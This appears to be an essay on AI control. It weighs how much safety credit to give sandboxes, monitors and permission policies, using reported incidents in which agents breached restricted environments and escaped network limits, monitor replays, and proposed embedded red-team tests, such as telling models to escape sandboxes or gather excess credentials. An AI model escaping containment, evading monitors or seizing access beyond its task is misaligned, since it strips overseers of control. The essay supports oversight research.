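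The report is inconsistent about which harness OpenAI tested. One passage refers to the harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and another attributes a drop of "over 100x" to the ChatGPT harness. In either case, the harness and the instructions changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A four-condition test, with each harness under each set of instructions, could separate them.

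The largest limitation for control research is that OpenAI's production instructions only encourage the model to stay within bounds. The experiment therefore measures how often a model that isn't trying to cause harm oversteps those bounds under pressure, which is useful for predicting accidents. The instructions belong in a realistic testbed but should receive no security credit. Any part of the harness that blocks an action without relying on the model to comply could receive credit once researchers had tested it separately.

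In Codex's auto-review mode, a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run, and can block them or ask the user. OpenAI ran it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI did not report a false alarm rate. The agents in those records had also never faced auto-review, so the test doesn't measure how an agent would respond to it.

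The same limit applies to other replays. OpenAI placed a model back in a small set of internal situations where it had previously misbehaved, but with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. The model could at least react to the new safeguards in this test. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company had used those failures to design its new evaluations and monitoring. Catching those failures is necessary, but it is weaker evidence than catching failures the designers had never seen.

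### Evidence that should earn credit

Real incidents can provide direct evidence of how one layer performs after another has failed, which no replay can. In July, OpenAI's containment failed and its monitoring did not alert anyone in time to prevent the breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in September a model got past the network limits again, but monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring between the two incidents, so the second is better evidence about the current system. But it is only one case, reported by the company itself, and the model may not have been trying to hide.

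The September case deserves more weight than OpenAI's replay of the July incident because nobody knew in advance what the monitors would have to catch in September. According to the replay, the new monitoring would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape.

Companies can't wait for incidents to test every control, so most evidence will have to come from deliberate tests. *Embedded Assessments* proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Their tests would supply many of the numbers that a credit estimate needs:

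| Proposed test | What it would contribute |
|---|---|
| Compare the rules for sandboxing with how agents actually run | The share of agents that the control covers |
| Instruct capable models to try to escape from production sandboxes | The failure rate of the sandbox |
| Check whether a compromised service could give an agent internet access | Shared weaknesses and indirect routes |
| Measure whether, and how soon, staff detect an escape | The monitor's failure rate after the sandbox has failed |
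| Try to obtain credentials, data or computing power beyond the task | The failure rate of the permission policy |
| Review how agents receive additional permissions | How quickly the policy loosens |
| Send agent activity through the live monitoring system | Coverage, including activity that no monitor sees |
| Follow flagged cases to a decision | Losses between an alert and a response |

The fourth test is the most valuable for assigning credit because it measures two layers together. The paper also recommends testing monitoring end to end, since some weaknesses appear only where one system hands over to another.

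In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. METR said that at least one would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. This is a strong reason to test the live system, because a copy built from the company's documents would probably have lacked that flaw.

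The paper acknowledges that nobody seems to have tried its tests of security controls and permissions. Companies may not want to show outsiders their sandbox settings, and a test attack on a production system could interrupt real work. This kind of work can also be expensive. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident but stayed for six, and their AI-assisted analysis of the records cost roughly $400,000.

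In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups for a first phase of embedded assessments. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people working inside the company for four months. It will assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can elicit it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions concern the models and the monitoring, not whether a sandbox can be escaped or an account has too many permissions, so even a favorable result would add little to the credit for those controls. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

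Until such tests are common, a testbed builder can match credit to the evidence for each control. A written policy shows only what a company intends, so it should earn no credit. Proof that a control is active on the relevant agents justifies including it in the testbed, with a failure rate that researchers vary over a wide range. Researchers can narrow that range after a capable red team has attacked the control directly. The control and the protocol should earn credit as a combination only after a test of both together, because separate tests don't show whether they fail on the same attacks.

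Credit should also expire. *Embedded Assessments* favors continuous assessment, with public reports at least every quarter, because monitoring systems change constantly. A new model is an equally good reason to test again. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to validate its safeguards. Validating safeguards first is the right order, although safeguards that hold against a model from a smaller run may not hold against the model from the larger run that follows.
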